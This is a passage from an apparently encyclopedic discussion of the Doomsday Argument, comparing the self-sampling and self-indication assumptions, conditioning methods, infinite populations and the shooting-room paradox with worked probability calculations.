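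Nobody knows the objective chance of extinction, so this doesn't settle the matter for us. Thomas extends the idea to other estimates. When people judge that two futures are equally likely, they have normally taken their own place in history into account already, so they should not adjust for it again. A defender of the Doomsday Argument has to say that they have overlooked what their place in history implies. This seems hard to maintain for an ordinary estimate of, say, the risk from asteroids, since the people who made it knew what century they were living in.

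Thomas accepts an awkward consequence of his view. Suppose the longer future consisted of a million distant groups of people, each an exact copy of the population in the shorter future. He could never find out which group he belonged to, so he would have to be extremely confident of the longer future, even if he knew its chance was only 50%.

### Sets of priors

Benétreau-Dupin objects that Gott's version seems to get information out of ignorance. It starts from a prior meant to represent ignorance of the total and ends with 95% confidence that the total is below 20 times our rank. He proposes representing ignorance with a set of priors instead of one. A person updates every prior in the set by Bayes' theorem and believes only what all the results have in common.

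Olum's two totals show how this works. Suppose the set contains every prior for the short future strictly between zero and one. The argument turns a prior of $p$ into $1000p/(1 + 999p)$. For any posterior $q$ between zero and one, the set contains a prior that leads to it, namely

$$p = \frac{q}{1000 - 999q}$$

If the set of priors contains every value between zero and one, it still does after updating. A posterior of 1%, for example, comes from a prior of about 1 in 99,000. On the log-odds scale, the set covers the whole line, and shifting the whole line by 30 decibels leaves it unchanged. A set that stops short of zero and one can narrow. For instance, the argument turns a range from 1% to 99% into one from 91% to 99.999%.

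Benétreau-Dupin applies this to Gott's version and concludes that a suitable set of priors yields no prediction about the total. His example priors don't support that conclusion. They are proportional to $1/N^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ above 1, and he says the upper limit on the total at 95% confidence grows without bound as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But after updating on our rank $r$, the probability that the total is at most $x$ is $1 - (r/x)^\gamma$, which puts the limit at $20^{1/\gamma}$ times our rank. The limit therefore never exceeds Gott's figure of 20 times our rank.

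His conclusion does hold for the wider set he describes, which includes any prior that decreases towards zero as the total grows. Some of these priors are almost flat up to an enormous maximum. If that maximum is a billion times our rank, the 95% limit is about 350 million times our rank. Because the set includes priors with arbitrarily high maximums, no single upper limit holds for every prior in it.

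The drawback is that no other evidence of finite strength can narrow a set of priors that reaches towards both zero and one either. Suppose astronomers reported an approaching asteroid, with a likelihood ratio of a billion in favour of extinction this century. Every probability in the set would rise, but the set would still contain every value between zero and one. A person with such a set can no more learn from the evidence than someone who starts at zero, even though none of her priors is exactly zero or one.

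She would also have trouble deciding what to do. Under a rule that Benétreau-Dupin quotes from the philosopher James Joyce, she must prefer one action to another if the first has higher expected utility on every prior in her set. A costly precaution never passes this test, because the set always contains priors so close to zero that it isn't worth the cost. If she left out all priors below one in a million, the asteroid report would raise her lowest credence to 99.9%.

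## Whether existing at all is evidence for a large population

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to the number of observers. SIA cancels the Doomsday Argument, even if you also accept the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

Olum traces the idea to the philosopher Dennis Dieks, who published it in 1992. Two years later, Kopf and his co-authors proved that the cancellation is exact, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock defended the assumption in 1999. Bostrom gave it its name but rejects it, as does Leslie. Dieks himself came to have strong reservations about it, according to Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*

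### How the two effects cancel

For Olum's short future of 200 billion people and long future of 200 trillion, the whole calculation fits on one line:

$$\frac{P(\text{short} \mid \text{existence, rank})}{P(\text{long} \mid \text{existence, rank})} = \frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{long})} \times \underbrace{\frac{N_{\text{short}}}{N_{\text{long}}}}_{\text{existence}} \times \underbrace{\frac{N_{\text{long}}}{N_{\text{short}}}}_{\text{rank}} = \frac{P(\text{short})}{P(\text{long})}$$

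A person's existence favours the long future by 1,000 to one, and her birth rank favours the short future by the same factor. If she gives the short future a prior of 1%, she would lower it to about one in 100,000 on learning that she exists, then raise it back to 1% on learning her rank. The two updates cancel because each future contains exactly one person with her rank. The extra people in the long future all have ranks above 200 billion, so none of them could have been in her position.

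### Whether you were bound to exist

Olum compares two experiments. In both, an experimenter tosses a fair coin, fills ten numbered rooms if it lands heads and 1,000 if it lands tails, and you find yourself in one of the first ten.

- If she picks everyone at random from a large pool, being picked at all favours tails by 100 to one. Being in one of the first ten rooms then favours heads by 100 to one, so you should end at 50%.
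- If she had promised to include you whatever happened, being there tells you nothing about the coin. Your room number still favours heads by 100 to one, so you should end at 99%.

Olum thinks being born is like the random selection, because it treats everyone alike. The experimenter can promise a place to at most ten people, since there are only ten places if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, at least 990 participants have no such promise. To defend the Doomsday Argument, you would have to believe that you were bound to exist but most people in a long future were not.

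He also points out that reasoning without SIA produces a strange jump in credence. Suppose God creates ten billion people if a coin lands tails and $N$ people if it lands heads, and all you know is that you exist. Under SIA, your credence in heads is $N/(N + 10^{10})$, which falls smoothly to zero as $N$ does. Without SIA, it stays at 50% down to $N = 1$, then drops to zero at $N = 0$, because heads would then mean that you didn't exist.

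Rejecting SIA also seems to give people power over events they can't influence. Olum adapts an example of Bostrom's in which a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and causing great damage without killing everyone. People make a binding plan to colonise space if and only if it explodes. If colonisation would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000, the Doomsday Argument lowers the probability of an explosion from 90% to about 0.9%. It does so even if the star has already exploded and the light hasn't reached us yet.

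Ćirković considers this inconclusive. Philosophers have defended the idea that later events can affect earlier ones, as long as nobody can use the effect to prevent its own cause. Nobody could do that here. This reply shows that the example involves no contradiction, but it gives no reason to believe that we could learn so much about a star by making a plan.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is a story set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, which they consider about equally plausible. On one theory, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the other, it is larger and contains a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother. He says the larger universe is already a trillion times more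 likely because it has a trillion times as many observers.

Birth rank doesn't cancel the effect in this case, because the additional observers live on other planets with their own histories. Many of them could share the philosopher's position, including the rank of 60 billionth member of their species.

Odds of a trillion to one are finite, at 120 decibels, but collecting enough evidence to overcome them would be hard. Neal (2006) notes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that fraud, incompetence or bad luck is much more probable than one in a trillion. If the experiment has a one in a million chance of wrongly favouring the smaller universe, its likelihood ratio can be at most about a million. After seeing the result, the philosopher would still be a million to one sure of the larger universe.

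Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the theories are equally plausible beforehand. He compares the case to one where everyone accepts a single theory in which both kinds of universe exist. Nearly all observers would then live in the large universes, and everyone would agree that we probably do too. He sees no reason to treat possible observers differently from actual ones.

Ćirković objects that Olum sometimes assumes what he needs to prove. Leslie had described a theory that planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy. Finding the Sun at that distance would seem to support the theory strongly. Under SIA, however, the theory starts out much less probable than the rival view that planets are everywhere, because it predicts far fewer observers, and the finding only makes the two equally probable. Olum says that this low starting probability is reasonable,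 but Ćirković replies that the only reason for it is SIA itself. He concludes that nobody has given a compelling reason to accept SIA apart from its cancelling the Doomsday Argument.

Olum himself raises a harder case, in which a crank believes that every planet has $10^{10^{100}}$ copies on "other planes". Every reputable scientist thinks this is nonsense, but the chance that they are all wrong is surely greater than one in $10^{10^{100}}$, so under SIA the crank's theory seems more probable than theirs. Olum suggests that a theory's prior should perhaps shrink in proportion to the size of the universe it describes. The larger universe in Bostrom's story would then have a prior a trillion times smaller, which would cancel the effect of its having a trillion times as many observers, and the physicists would still have reason to do their experiment.

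He supports this with the example of a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises to return $10 tomorrow. Most people would refuse, so they presumably think the chance of payment is below 10%. They would also refuse if the stranger promised $10 million, which puts the chance below one in ten million. Ćirković says he would happily hand over the dollar for a promise of $10 million. He adds that our suspicion of strangers depends on what we know about people, and suggests a slot machine as a fairer comparison. Most of us would be more willing to put a dollar into a machine with a $1 million prize than into one with a $10 prize.

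Lowering the prior for large populations could also bring back the Doomsday Argument. If we gave a human future with 1,000 times as many people a prior 1,000 times lower, SIA would only restore the odds to even, and birth rank would then favour the short future by 1,000 to one. A defender of Olum's suggestion needs a reason to give lower priors to large universes but not to long futures. One possible reason is that we can estimate humanity's prospects from known risks but have no comparable way to estimate the size of the universe.

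### Using everything you remember

Neal tries to avoid both assumptions. In his method, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, you update on the fact that *someone* exists with all your memories, but not on the fact that this person is you.

He gives the example of an experiment with between 1 and 20 participants, where each number is equally probable beforehand. Everyone tosses a coin three times, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on somebody having got that sequence, 20 participants become about seven times as probable as one. But you also know that this person has your hair colour, went to your school and shares your opinion of rice pudding. If each participant has a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ of matching the whole description, the probability that at least one of $n$ participants matches it is

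$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx n\varepsilon$$

so 20 participants become 20 times as probable as one, as they would under SIA.

When Neal applies this to the Doomsday Argument, the factor of $1/N$ disappears. Your memories include your birth rank, and only one human can have that rank. The probability that this human also has the rest of your memories doesn't depend on how many people are born later. Your evidence therefore rules out totals below your rank and leaves the relative probabilities of the other totals unchanged.

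For theories about the universe, Neal's method gives almost the same results as SIA. A universe with more observers is more likely to contain someone with your memories, so the method also favours the philosopher's larger universe. The advantage of a larger universe stops growing only once the universe is so large that someone with your memories almost certainly exists. Neal estimates that there are about $10^{30{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible sets of human memories, but at most about $10^{42}$ observers in the part of the universe we can see.

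He defends the preference when two theories differ in how densely observers are packed, arguing that two people with the same information should agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are either 1,000 humans and 100 Martians, or 100 of each, and that they form as many human–Martian pairs as possible. You are a human with a Martian companion. If you use SSA and count only humans in your reference class, your chance of having a companion was 10% in the first case and 100% in the second, which favours the second by ten to one. Your companion, counting only Martians, was certain to be in a pair either way and so stays at even odds. Under SIA, your existence as a human favours the first case by ten to one, which brings you back to even odds too.

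Neal acknowledges that people who use SSA without SIA can also agree, if they both include humans and Martians in their reference class. So the example is a good argument against narrow reference classes, but it doesn't show that SIA is right. He also thinks no clear conclusion follows when the theories differ in the size of the universe, as they do in Bostrom's story.

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, objects to using the improbability of one's memories as evidence. Suppose you learn that the British National Lottery once drew 6, 17, 24, 29, 33 and 36. The probability of that result in any one draw was about one in 14 million, but it would be evidence of many draws only if somebody had chosen the numbers before finding out that they had come up. Simpson argues that nobody chose your memories in advance, so you can't use them this way either.

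The analogy depends on how you learned the numbers. If somebody picked one past draw and told you its result, you would have heard a result however many draws there had been. But if nobody had to exist, you might never have existed to learn anything. This is the same question Olum raises about the two experiments, and the lottery doesn't answer it.

### Adding a sampling step

Brewer and colleagues also update on the existence of someone with all your memories, but they multiply the probability that such a person exists by the probability of selecting that person from everyone who exists. This is Full Indexical Conditioning. They explain the selection by imagining a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories. The professor can't predict which of the $N$ observers will use it, and so gives each a probability of $1/N$.

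For someone with birth rank $r$, the likelihood of a total of $N$ humans is then

$$P(\text{exists}) \times P(\text{selected} \mid \text{exists}) = \varepsilon \times \frac{1}{N} \qquad \text{for } N \ge r$$

This is the likelihood in the Doomsday Argument, apart from the constant $\varepsilon$. In a universe with $M$ observers, any of whom could have had your memories, the probability that you exist is about $M\varepsilon$. Multiplying this by $1/M$ gives $\varepsilon$ for any $M$, so the philosopher no longer has a reason to prefer the larger universe.

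The difference from Neal's method is large when we know little else. Suppose a woman gives equal credence to every tenfold range for the probability that life arises on a suitable planet, from one in a trillion up to one. Her credence that this probability is above one in 1,000 is then 25%. On Neal's method, her existence raises that to 99.9%. Brewer and his co-authors consider this conclusion far too strong. With their sampling step, her existence is evidence only against values so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere.

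They write that the $1/N$ likelihood "mildly downweights" very large human populations. That is fair if the rival totals differ by a factor of two or three, or if other evidence has already settled the matter. But Olum's two futures differ by a factor of 1,000, which turns even odds into a 99.9% probability of the smaller population.

Neal objects that the $1/N$ factor applies equally to the past, so the last human alive would have reason to think that few people had ever lived. Brewer and his co-authors accept this, but reply that she would know a great deal about the past. Suppose she had initially given a one in a billion chance to the historical record being so wrong that 60 million people had lived instead of 60 billion. The factor of 1,000 would raise that chance to only one in a million. We have no such record of the future, so our credences about it are easier to change.

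| Method | Effect of your evidence on Olum's two futures | Effect on the two universes |
|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 1,000 to one for the short future | none |
| SSA with SIA | none | a trillion to one for the larger |
| Full Non-indexical Conditioning | none | about a trillion to one for the larger |
| Full Indexical Conditioning | 1,000 to one for the short future | none |

Each of these methods leads to at least one of the two conclusions that people find hard to accept, but none produces certainty, because all the factors are finite.

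### A doomsday result under either assumption

Simpson claims to have a version of the Doomsday Argument that works with or without SIA. He imagines a million balls divided equally among an unknown number of urns and numbered from 1 in each urn. Someone pours all the balls together and draws a number 20. If each urn held 20 balls, 50,000 balls have that number, but if each held 2,000, only 500 do. The draw therefore favours 20 balls per urn over 2,000 by 100 to one. The total is a million in both cases, so favouring larger totals, as SIA does, makes no difference.

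The urns stand for planets with civilisations, and the balls for the observers born there. Simpson assumes that the sizes of civilisations follow a Pareto distribution, in which most are small and a few are enormous, and he gives equal weight to every tenfold range for the smallest size. A person of rank $r$ should then have a posterior of $r/N^2$ for her own civilisation's total, which is also Gott's result. If $b$ people are born each year, the probability of extinction within $t$ years is

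$$P(\text{extinct within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{bt}{r + bt}$$

With a rank of 100 billion and 140 million births a year, this gives a risk of about 0.14% for the first year. Simpson allows the rank to be up to three times higher or lower, which raises the average to about 0.17%. He puts the risk this century at roughly 0.2% a year and the probability of extinction by 2100 at 13%, and he gives humanity an even chance of lasting another 700 years.

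The result depends on his prior for the total number of observers everywhere, which he assumes is independent of the size of civilisations. So if civilisations are typically 1,000 times larger, there must be 1,000 times fewer of them. This seems backwards, because the number of planets that develop intelligent life depends on what happens before civilisations arise, while how long civilisations survive depends on what happens afterwards. If we discovered that advanced technology was safer than we had thought, we would expect more observers in total and would have no reason to expect fewer civilisations.

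If instead the *number* of civilisations doesn't depend on their size, larger civilisations mean more observers, and SIA raises their probability by exactly the factor by which Simpson's argument lowers it. With the rest of his model unchanged, the posterior becomes proportional to $1/N$ instead of $1/N^2$, and it can add up to one only if the total population $N$ has a maximum. With a maximum of a billion times our rank, the risk in the first year falls from 0.14% to about 0.007%, and it approaches zero as the maximum rises. Neal reaches a similar conclusion about a universe with many intelligent species, because the probability that someone has your memories depends on how many species reach your rank, not on how long they last after that.

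Simpson's result does hold on both priors for people who use SSA alone and count observers on every planet. Their reasoning depends on the share of all observers who have their rank, which halves if every civilisation doubles in size, however many civilisations there are. So his argument gives them a reason to worry, but it doesn't refute people who rely on SIA.

### Whether there is a right probability

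In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) asks only what a person should do, not which probability is correct. Suppose a fair coin toss creates one person on heads and two identical people on tails. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. They all reason alike, so they all make the same choice.

Someone who wants to maximise everyone's total wellbeing should pay up to 67p, because tails means two winners. Someone who wants to maximise average wellbeing should pay no more than 50p, because a second winner doesn't raise the average. The first price matches a credence of two thirds in tails, as under SIA, and the second matches a credence of one half, as under SSA. But both agree that the coin was fair, and their prices differ only because they value different things.

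Armstrong treats the presumptuous philosopher the same way. A philosopher who cares only about himself should bet on the two universes at even odds, but one who cares about everyone's total winnings should bet on the larger universe even at very unfavorable odds, because if it exists, a vast number of philosophers will make the same bet and win.

His version of the Doomsday Argument uses two coupons. An event $X$ has probability $p$ and would ensure humanity's survival, so that $N_{\text{long}}$ people live in total instead of $N_{\text{short}}$. An unrelated event $Y$ also has probability $p$. A woman can have a coupon that pays £1 if $X$ happens or one that pays £1 if $Y$ happens. If she wants to maximise average wellbeing, £1 is worth less to her the more people there are to average over, and the coupons are worth

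$$\text{coupon on } X: \; \frac{p}{N_{\text{long}}} \qquad\qquad \text{coupon on } Y: \; p\left[\frac{p}{N_{\text{long}}} + \frac{1-p}{N_{\text{short}}}\right]$$

With $p = 1/2$ and Olum's two totals, the coupon on $Y$ is worth about 500 times as much to her. She considers $X$ and $Y$ equally probable, so choosing that coupon doesn't mean she expects humanity to die out. Someone who wanted to maximise total wellbeing would have no preference between the coupons. Armstrong concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary probabilities warrant.

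This works if we already have those ordinary probabilities, which Armstrong takes as given. It is less helpful to someone who has no bet to make and wants to know whether her birth rank should change her mind about humanity's survival.

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that some questions of this kind have no uniquely rational answer. If you wake up and don't know what time it is, you can base your credences on how long people usually sleep. You are uncertain about what happened in the world (how long you slept), although this sounds like uncertainty about your place in it. But suppose someone makes a perfect duplicate of you, and you don't know whether you are the original or the copy. You could know every physical fact about both and still not know which one you are. Adlam calls this "pure" self-locating uncertainty. No physical process put you into one body or the other,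 so there is no objective chance for your credence to match. She argues that you may divide your credence between the two however you like, as long as the total is right. She also argues that bets can't settle the matter because the best bet depends on your goals, much as Armstrong found.

The $1/N$ in the Doomsday Argument comes from dividing credence equally among everyone who ever lives. If people were free to divide it unequally, they could avoid the argument's conclusion. For example, someone could divide her credence within the long future equally among only its first 200 billion people. Her birth rank would then be equally probable in both of Olum's futures, so learning it would not change her credence in either one.

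Adlam's argument probably doesn't extend this far. Pure uncertainty, as she defines it, requires observers whose experiences are indistinguishable, and a medieval farmer's experiences are easy to tell from a modern astronomer's. The argument applies most directly to people who have forgotten everything they could use to work out when they live. When defenders of the Doomsday Argument ask what we would believe if we didn't know our birth rank, they are asking us to imagine nearly that situation.

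## Infinite populations and results of exactly zero or one

So far, all the likelihood ratios from birth rank and from existence have been finite because every hypothesis had finitely many observers. A hypothesis with infinitely many observers can move a moderate prior to zero or one.

Suppose a woman gives a prior of 99% to an endless human future, in which births never stop, and 1% to Olum's short future of 200 billion people. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), her chance of having her particular birth rank is one in 200 billion if the future is short. In a future of $N$ people it is $1/N$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so in an endless future it would seem to be exactly zero. Bayes' theorem then gives

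$$P(\text{endless} \mid \text{rank}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0}{0.99 \times 0 + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{200 \text{ billion}}} = 0$$

She was almost certain that births would go on forever, and learning her birth rank has made her completely certain that they won't. Normally a credence falls to exactly zero because the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, as finding a living bird contradicts the claim that its species is extinct. But her rank doesn't contradict an endless future, since someone in that future would be certain to have it.

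She also can't infer from the result when births will stop. If she had assigned her 1% to a future of $2 \times 10^{20}$ people, she would now be certain of that future instead.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) leads to the opposite extreme. If she gives an infinite universe a prior of 1% and a finite one 99%, the infinite universe still gets infinitely more weight because it has infinitely more observers. Her credence in it becomes one, and no later finding by astronomers could change her mind. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (Pereira, 2020) quotes Bostrom's objection that the size of the universe is "an open scientific question" that nobody can settle from an armchair. But she would learn nothing about human extinction, because civilisations in an infinite universe could all be short-lived.

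For human futures of finite length, SSA and SIA together leave the prior unchanged. So if she calculates for a future of $N$ people and then lets $N$ grow without limit, her credence stays at 99%. If she starts with an endless future instead, updating on her existence raises her credence in that future to one. Her birth rank then has probability zero, so updating on it would mean dividing zero by zero.

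### No fair draw from an endless list

The posterior of zero depends on treating all the birth ranks in an endless future as equally probable. *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (Bartha and Hitchcock 1999) explains that standard probability theory doesn't allow this. The probabilities of all the ranks must add up to one, but if every rank has the same probability $k$, they add up to zero when $k$ is zero and to infinity when $k$ is above zero.

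The woman could divide her credence unequally among the possible ranks. She could assume that, if the future is endless, she has a 50% chance of being among the first 200 billion people, with each of those ranks equally probable. Her rank would then be half as probable in the endless future as in the short one, so her credence in the endless future would fall only from 99% to 98%. But under SSA she has no reason to choose 50% over any other figure, and she would no longer be treating herself as a random draw.

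De Finetti thought a rational person should be free to give every ticket in an infinite lottery the same chance of winning, so he rejected countable additivity. Under that rule, the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Without it, every ticket can have probability zero even though some ticket is certain to win.

Suppose the woman gives 99% to an endless future and spreads the other 1% over all the finite totals, so that each has some positive probability. Whatever her rank is, it has a positive probability if the total is finite and probability zero if it isn't. She therefore knows in advance that learning her rank will lower her probability of an endless future from 99% to zero. Lester Dubins devised a paradox of this type, in which people seem able to reason to a foregone conclusion. Howson (2018), in *Repelling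 a Prussian charge with a solution to a paradox of Dubins*, argues that the usual rule for updating defeats itself in such cases. If he is right, she has no good reason to accept the posterior of zero, since she used that rule to get it.

She could instead define the answer for an infinite population as the limit of the answers for finite ones. But this is a further assumption, and the limit can depend on how she takes it. In the usual order, half of all whole numbers are even. The list 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, … also includes every whole number eventually, but only a third of its entries are even. The people in a single human history are naturally ordered by birth, but observers scattered across an infinite universe have no natural order, so the proportion of them with a rank of 60 billion could be almost anything.

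### Accepting infinite cases or ruling them out

Some philosophers are willing to accept conclusions of this kind. Lacki (2021) reports in *The Noonday Argument* that Leslie uses the Doomsday Argument against the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, because that interpretation implies that the number of observers grows exponentially. Pereira thinks a preference for larger universes may be less illogical than it sounds. He proposes that nothing about existence is arbitrary, so if a large universe and a small one are equally plausible, both exist.

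Neal prefers to consider only universes too small to be likely to contain two observers with exactly the same memories. He warns that extreme thought experiments have produced spurious paradoxes elsewhere, which is a sensible reason not to reject a method because of what it implies about infinity. But a person who has to decide what to believe and leaves out infinite universes is in effect giving them a prior of zero. That is hard to justify, since Neal notes that inflationary cosmology, a leading account of the early universe, favours an infinite universe.

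Leaving out infinite universes may not be enough. Suppose a person gives a prior of 1/2 to a universe with one trillion observers, 1/4 to two trillion, 1/8 to four trillion and so on. Every universe is finite, and the priors add to one. Under SIA, she must multiply each prior by the number of observers, which gives every size the same weight, so she has an infinite lottery again. SIA works only if the expected number of observers under her prior is finite.

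Olum's suggestion that a theory's prior should shrink in proportion to the size of its universe would prevent this, but it would give an infinite universe a prior of exactly zero. A tiny positive prior wouldn't help, because SIA raises any positive prior for an infinite universe to one. Ćirković also points out that a preference for simple theories is different from a preference about the number of observers, and adds that the simpler theory may be the one with more observers. A universe that continues in the same way forever may well be simpler to describe than one that stops.

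Neal's own method, which updates on the existence of someone with all your memories, can favor a larger universe only to a limited degree. In his coin-tossing experiment, each participant has a one in eight chance of getting heads, tails, tails. The probability that somebody gets that sequence can't exceed one, so learning only that somebody did can favor a million participants over one participant by at most a factor of eight.

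The same limit applies to your full set of memories, but it is so high that it makes little practical difference. By Neal's estimates, your memories would favour an infinite universe over one with $10^{42}$ observers by about 300 billion decibels. Your credence in the infinite universe would not be exactly one, but no experiment could noticeably lower it.

Beyond the limit, observations stop being evidence. The radiation left over from the early universe is about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Pereira notes that in a large enough universe, chance fluctuations will lead a few observers to measure 3.1 degrees. If the true temperature were 3.1 degrees, a few observers would similarly measure 2.7. Either way, someone is almost certain to have the memories of an astronomer who measured 2.7 degrees, so the existence of such a person is no evidence of the true temperature.

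Neal acknowledges that this problem might seem to force us to accept SSA. Most observers measure the temperature correctly, so someone who reasons as if she were a random observer can trust her instruments. But this reasoning works in an infinite universe only if "most" has a clear meaning there. SSA also seems to give an infinite universe a posterior probability of zero whenever the alternatives include a finite one.

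### The presumptuous solipsist

Unrestricted SSA counts against every kind of large population. Lacki observes that it counts against the existence of aliens, and of conscious birds and mammals, because you might have been any of them instead. He then applies it to solipsism, the view that you are the only conscious being and everyone else is an illusion.

Suppose you give solipsism, the view that nobody else is conscious, a prior probability of one in a billion. If all of the roughly 100 billion humans ever born were conscious, your chance of being this particular one was one in 100 billion. If solipsism is true, that chance was one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100 billion, which raises the odds to about 100 to one in favour of solipsism, so you should be about 99% confident that it is true.

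Lacki shows that the result is even more extreme if you treat yourself as a random *moment* of experience. If each moment lasts 100 seconds and the average life has lasted ten years, each person has had about three million moments. The likelihood ratio favouring the hypothesis that only your present moment exists is then about $3 \times 10^{17}$. If the only alternative to solipsism were an infinite population, any positive prior probability for solipsism would become exactly one.

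External evidence can't easily correct this. Lacki imagines that astronomers discover a civilisation spanning the galaxy. SSA could count against such a civilisation by a factor of more than $10^{40}$, while the chance that the astronomers faked their data might be one in a billion. Someone who relied on SSA would have to conclude that the astronomers were lying.

You could avoid this conclusion by giving solipsism a far smaller prior, but Lacki considers this no better than the extreme priors that SIA requires. You could also choose a very narrow reference class, such as people with exactly your present experience, but assuming you are typical would then give you almost no information about anything else.

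His own solution is to divide solipsism into more specific hypotheses. The only real person could have been a medieval farmer or anyone else who seems to have lived. If you divide your one-in-a-billion prior for solipsism equally among 100 billion such people, the hypothesis that *you* are the only real person has a prior of one in $10^{20}$. The likelihood ratio of 100 billion then raises it only back to one in a billion. This works because you no longer assume that you were bound to be the one person who existed. SIA rejects the same assumption.

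### The shooting room

Leslie's "shooting room" shows how infinite numbers can make a small risk look like a large one. In Bartha and Hitchcock's version, an executioner calls one person into a room and rolls two dice. If he rolls a double six, he kills everyone in the room and the game ends. Otherwise they leave safely, and he repeats this with nine new people, then 90, then 900, and so on. The population is infinite, and the room can hold any number of people.

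The game ends with probability one, for the same reason that a coin tossed forever almost surely lands heads at some point. When it ends, 90% of everyone who entered will be in the final group and die, or all of them if it ends in the first round. Suppose a man called George enters. Whether he dies depends on one roll of the dice, so he should put his probability of dying at 1/36, or about 3%. His mother, Tracy, hears that he took part and that the game is over. She knows that about 90% of the participants died, so it seems that she should put the probability that he died at 90%. But both of them already knew that the game would almost surely end, so it is hard to see how hearing that it had ended could make such a difference.

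A cap on the number of rounds resolves the conflict. Suppose that after $M$ rounds without a double six, the executioner lets the last group go and stops. Let $b_n$ be the number of people in group $n$. The game reaches that group with probability $(35/36)^{n-1}$, and if it does, the group dies with probability 1/36. So

$$\frac{\text{expected deaths}}{\text{expected entrants}} = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{M} b_n \left(\frac{35}{36}\right)^{n-1} \times \frac{1}{36}}{\sum_{n=1}^{M} b_n \left(\frac{35}{36}\right)^{n-1}} = \frac{1}{36}$$

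This holds exactly for every $M$ and for groups of any size.

| Maximum rounds | Expected entrants | Expected deaths | Chance that the game ends in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.028 | 3% |
| 2 | 9.75 | 0.27 | 5% |
| 10 | about 780 million | about 22 million | 25% |
| 100 | about $6.2 \times 10^{97}$ | about $1.7 \times 10^{96}$ | 94% |

With a cap of 100 rounds, 94% of games end in deaths, and at least 90% of the people in each of those games die. In the other 6% of games, $10^{99}$ people walk out alive. These games are so large that they account for about 97% of expected entrants. Someone who learns only that George entered should therefore think he was very likely in a game where everyone survived.

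Without a cap, the expected number of entrants and the expected number of deaths are both infinite, so their ratio is undefined. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* shows that the paradox depends on this. In its "Brutal Room," the groups are the same sizes, but players lose on any roll except a double six. The game usually ends in the first round, and the expected number of players is only about 1.35. A player who is about to roll has a 35/36 chance of losing. Learning after the game how many people played may raise or lower her credence that she loses, but on average it is still 35/36. When groups grow tenfold, the conflict arises only if each group has at least a one in ten chance of winning.

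### What George's mother should think

Bartha and Hitchcock imagine that everyone in the population has a secret draft number, and that the executioner calls people in that order. If Tracy's credences are countably additive, she can't treat all the numbers as equally probable for George, so she must favour early ones. The dice don't depend on his number. Whichever group he might be in, his chance of entering and dying with it is 1/36 of his chance of entering with it. Adding up all the groups,

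$$P(\text{George enters and dies}) = \tfrac{1}{36}\,P(\text{George enters})$$

so Tracy should put his death at 1/36, and hearing that the game has ended changes nothing.

However, the number of rounds would change her credence. Suppose she thinks George has a 1/2 chance of being in the first group, 1/4 of being in the second, 1/8 of being in the third and so on. If the game ended in round two, the chance that he was in the fatal group is 1/3. If it ended in round ten, the chance is 1/1,023, because he was probably called much earlier.

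*Unbounded Expectations* objects that everyone in the population has the same evidence and so should have the same credences about their own number. If each person gave a probability of 1/2 to being number one, a bookmaker could offer 100 of them even bets of £1 on it. Each would think the bet was fair, but at most one could win, so together they would lose at least £98. The objection succeeds only if a guaranteed loss for a group shows that its members are irrational.

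Bartha and Hitchcock also analyse the case in which all draft numbers are equally probable, which means rejecting countable additivity. Starting from the capped game, they replace the cap with an infinite number from a system like the hyperreals, then construct ordinary real-valued probabilities for the original game. Once Tracy learns that George was called, her credence that the game ever ends falls from one to 5/162, or about 3%. If it does end, he has a 90% chance of having died. The two figures are then consistent:

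$$\frac{5}{162} \times \frac{9}{10} = \frac{1}{36}$$

Her credence can fall from one because there was no positive probability beforehand that George would be called. Bartha and Hitchcock see this as a possible answer to the charge of dogmatism.

However, the 3% conflicts with what she knows about the dice. *Unbounded Expectations* considers the chance that George survives his own round and the game ends in the next one. Given the dice, this chance is $35/36 \times 1/36$, or about 2.7%. Bartha and Hitchcock's figures imply 1/360, or about 0.28%. They used the known chances of the dice to put the probability of George's death at 1/36, so they need a reason to ignore those chances for the next roll.

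In a 1997 article on the shooting room and the Doomsday Argument, William Eckhardt replaced the shooting with a bet that players lose on a double six. He argued that a player is wrong to consider herself random or typical before she has lost. Before the roll, she has only about a 3% chance of being among the 90% of players who lose. His later book, *Paradoxes in Probability Theory*, traces startling claims about human destiny to a fallacy in a betting paradox.

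According to *Unbounded Expectations*, Eckhardt seems to allow players to consider themselves random once the game is over. A player would then put her chance of losing at 3% while knowing that after the game, but before learning her own result, she would almost surely put it at 90% or more. This violates the Reflection principle, which says roughly that if you know what you will rationally believe later, you should believe it now. The criticism doesn't affect Eckhardt's claim about the moment before the roll, which is the moment that matters to people who want to know their own risk.

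### The proportion who die and the risk of dying

The 90% figure depends on how fast the groups grow, not on how dangerous the room is. If the executioner had only a one-in-a-million chance of killing the group in each round, the game would still almost surely end, and about 90% of entrants would still die. Anyone who inferred their own risk from that proportion would therefore get the same answer however dangerous the room was.

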